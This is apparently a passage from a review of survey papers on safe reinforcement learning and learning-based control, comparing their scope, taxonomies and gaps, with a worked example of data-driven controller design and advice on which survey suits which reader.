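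The predictive controller by Koller and colleagues, which always keeps a planned route back to safety, shows how the 2015 scheme differs from the one by Brunke and colleagues. It fits both branches of the 2015 scheme, because it restricts the permitted policies and also uses a backup controller supplied from outside. It has a clear place in the scheme by Brunke and colleagues, as a method that starts with a rough model and a backup controller, learns the model's error, and satisfies its limits with a stated probability. The second description is more useful to a designer because it covers what the method needs and what it delivers, rather than which part of the learning algorithm was changed.

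Brunke and colleagues assume that the controller can measure the state, perhaps with some noise, and do not address how to estimate it. This omission matters because, as Doyle showed with his LQG counterexample, a guarantee that assumes a measured state may not hold when the controller has to estimate the state.

Shangding Gu and colleagues wrote a broader review, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first circulated in 2022 and later revised. They organise it around five questions: how a program can find a safe policy, how much data it needs, what applications exist, which benchmarks allow a fair comparison, and what problems remain. The second question is the most valuable addition, because the 2015 survey barely covers how many samples a method needs. They treat control theory as one of several sources of methods.

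Two shorter surveys focus on constraints, and *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) cites both. One of them, *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by Weiye Zhao and colleagues, covers constraints that must hold at every step. A policy that passes the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark could still break such a constraint. The survey distinguishes methods that are safe only after training has converged from methods that are safe throughout training.

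Akifumi Wachi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), examine how a designer should express a safety limit and how the different forms are related. Such relations can let a designer who wants a chance constraint on whole runs use an algorithm made for expected totals. The probability that a run contains at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps per run, so if an algorithm keeps that expected number below 0.01, at least 99 per cent of runs are entirely safe. However, the algorithm can be more cautious than the chance constraint requires. In runs of 100 steps, a policy that is unsafe in only 1 per cent of runs may have an expected total as high as 1, a hundred times the algorithm's limit.

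*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) covers only two tools from control theory, but it treats stability as a safety requirement in its own right. Surveys built around constrained MDPs can easily miss stability, since a policy may meet every limit on expected cost and still leave the system unstable.

### Surveys in 2026

The tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues, published in October 2026, marks ten years of conference sessions on learning-based control, with 182 papers. Its central table lists, for each family of methods, what the designer must know, what the program learns, how it measures its own error, and what guarantee results. Across the table, stronger guarantees require more prior knowledge. For model-free reinforcement learning, the required knowledge is "generally little" and the guarantee is "none intrinsic". For Gaussian processes,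 the designer must supply a kernel and a noise model, and can obtain limits that hold with a stated probability or for every model within the error bars.

It also has a family that the other surveys barely touch, in which the engineer designs a controller directly from recorded data without fitting a model. The method rests on a result by Jan Willems and colleagues about linear systems. If the recorded inputs varied enough, every possible behaviour of the system is a weighted sum of pieces of the record. Take the small system without disturbances, and suppose the engineer knows neither $a$ nor the strength of the motor. Two transitions are on record:

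| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.21 |

Multiplying the first row by 2.21 and the second by −1.1, then adding them, gives a row in which an input of −1.1 takes the state from 1 to 0. The engineer has therefore recovered the law $u = -1.1x$ without calculating $a$. The method still requires knowing in advance that the system is linear. If the records are noisy, the engineer also needs a bound on the noise, which reintroduces an uncertainty set in another form.

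Schoellig and colleagues concentrate on programs that finish learning before they control the machine, and discuss learning during operation only in places. Their tutorial therefore helps less with García and Fernández's main concern, which was how to avoid damage while the program is still learning.

A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shows how the emphasis has shifted since 2015. Its chapter on safety begins with constrained MDPs and devotes several sections to Lagrange multipliers and constrained policy optimisation. It then covers shields, recovery policies and barrier functions. Lyapunov functions and reachability come next, in the same section as risk-sensitive criteria, which had their own group in the 2015 scheme. Teacher advice has no section of its own. Its nearest successor is the recovery policy, a controller that takes over when the learner gets into trouble.

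### Choosing a survey

| Survey | Scope | Main division | Place of control theory | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández (2015) | safety and risk within reinforcement learning | changes to the objective or to the exploration | one sentence on robust control | stability, certified safe sets |
| Brunke and colleagues (2022) | robots that learn, from both fields | prior knowledge and level of safety | equal partner | state estimation, perception, several robots at once |
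| Gu and colleagues (2022, later revised) | safe reinforcement learning as a whole | five questions, from methods to open problems | one source of methods | design of robust controllers |
| Zhao and colleagues (2023) | limits at every step | safe after training or throughout it | source of methods for safe training | limits on averages, except for contrast |
| Wachi and colleagues (2024) | constrained reinforcement learning | mathematical form of the constraint | minor | methods without an explicit constraint |
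| *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) | certificates for learned policies | stability or staying within limits | supplies the certificates | methods that use neither function |
| Schoellig and colleagues (2026) | ten years of learning-based control | learning a model, designing from data, or learning a policy | foundation of the whole tutorial | most learning during operation |

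An engineer with a rough model of a robot should start with Brunke and colleagues, then read Schoellig and colleagues for more recent work. Someone who trains policies in a simulator and wants to compare algorithms, benchmarks and data requirements will get more from Gu and colleagues.

The survey by Wachi and colleagues is the best choice for a designer who hasn't yet decided what "safe" should mean for a machine. It is worth reading before choosing an algorithm, because the form of the constraint rules many algorithms out. If a single violation is unacceptable, Zhao and colleagues cover the methods, and the review of Lyapunov and barrier functions covers the proofs.

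The 2015 survey is out of date on algorithms, but it is still the best of these surveys for readers who plan to have a person or an existing controller watch over the learner. It is also the best for understanding why low variance, a good average or a pessimistic objective isn't enough by itself to prevent a helicopter from crashing.
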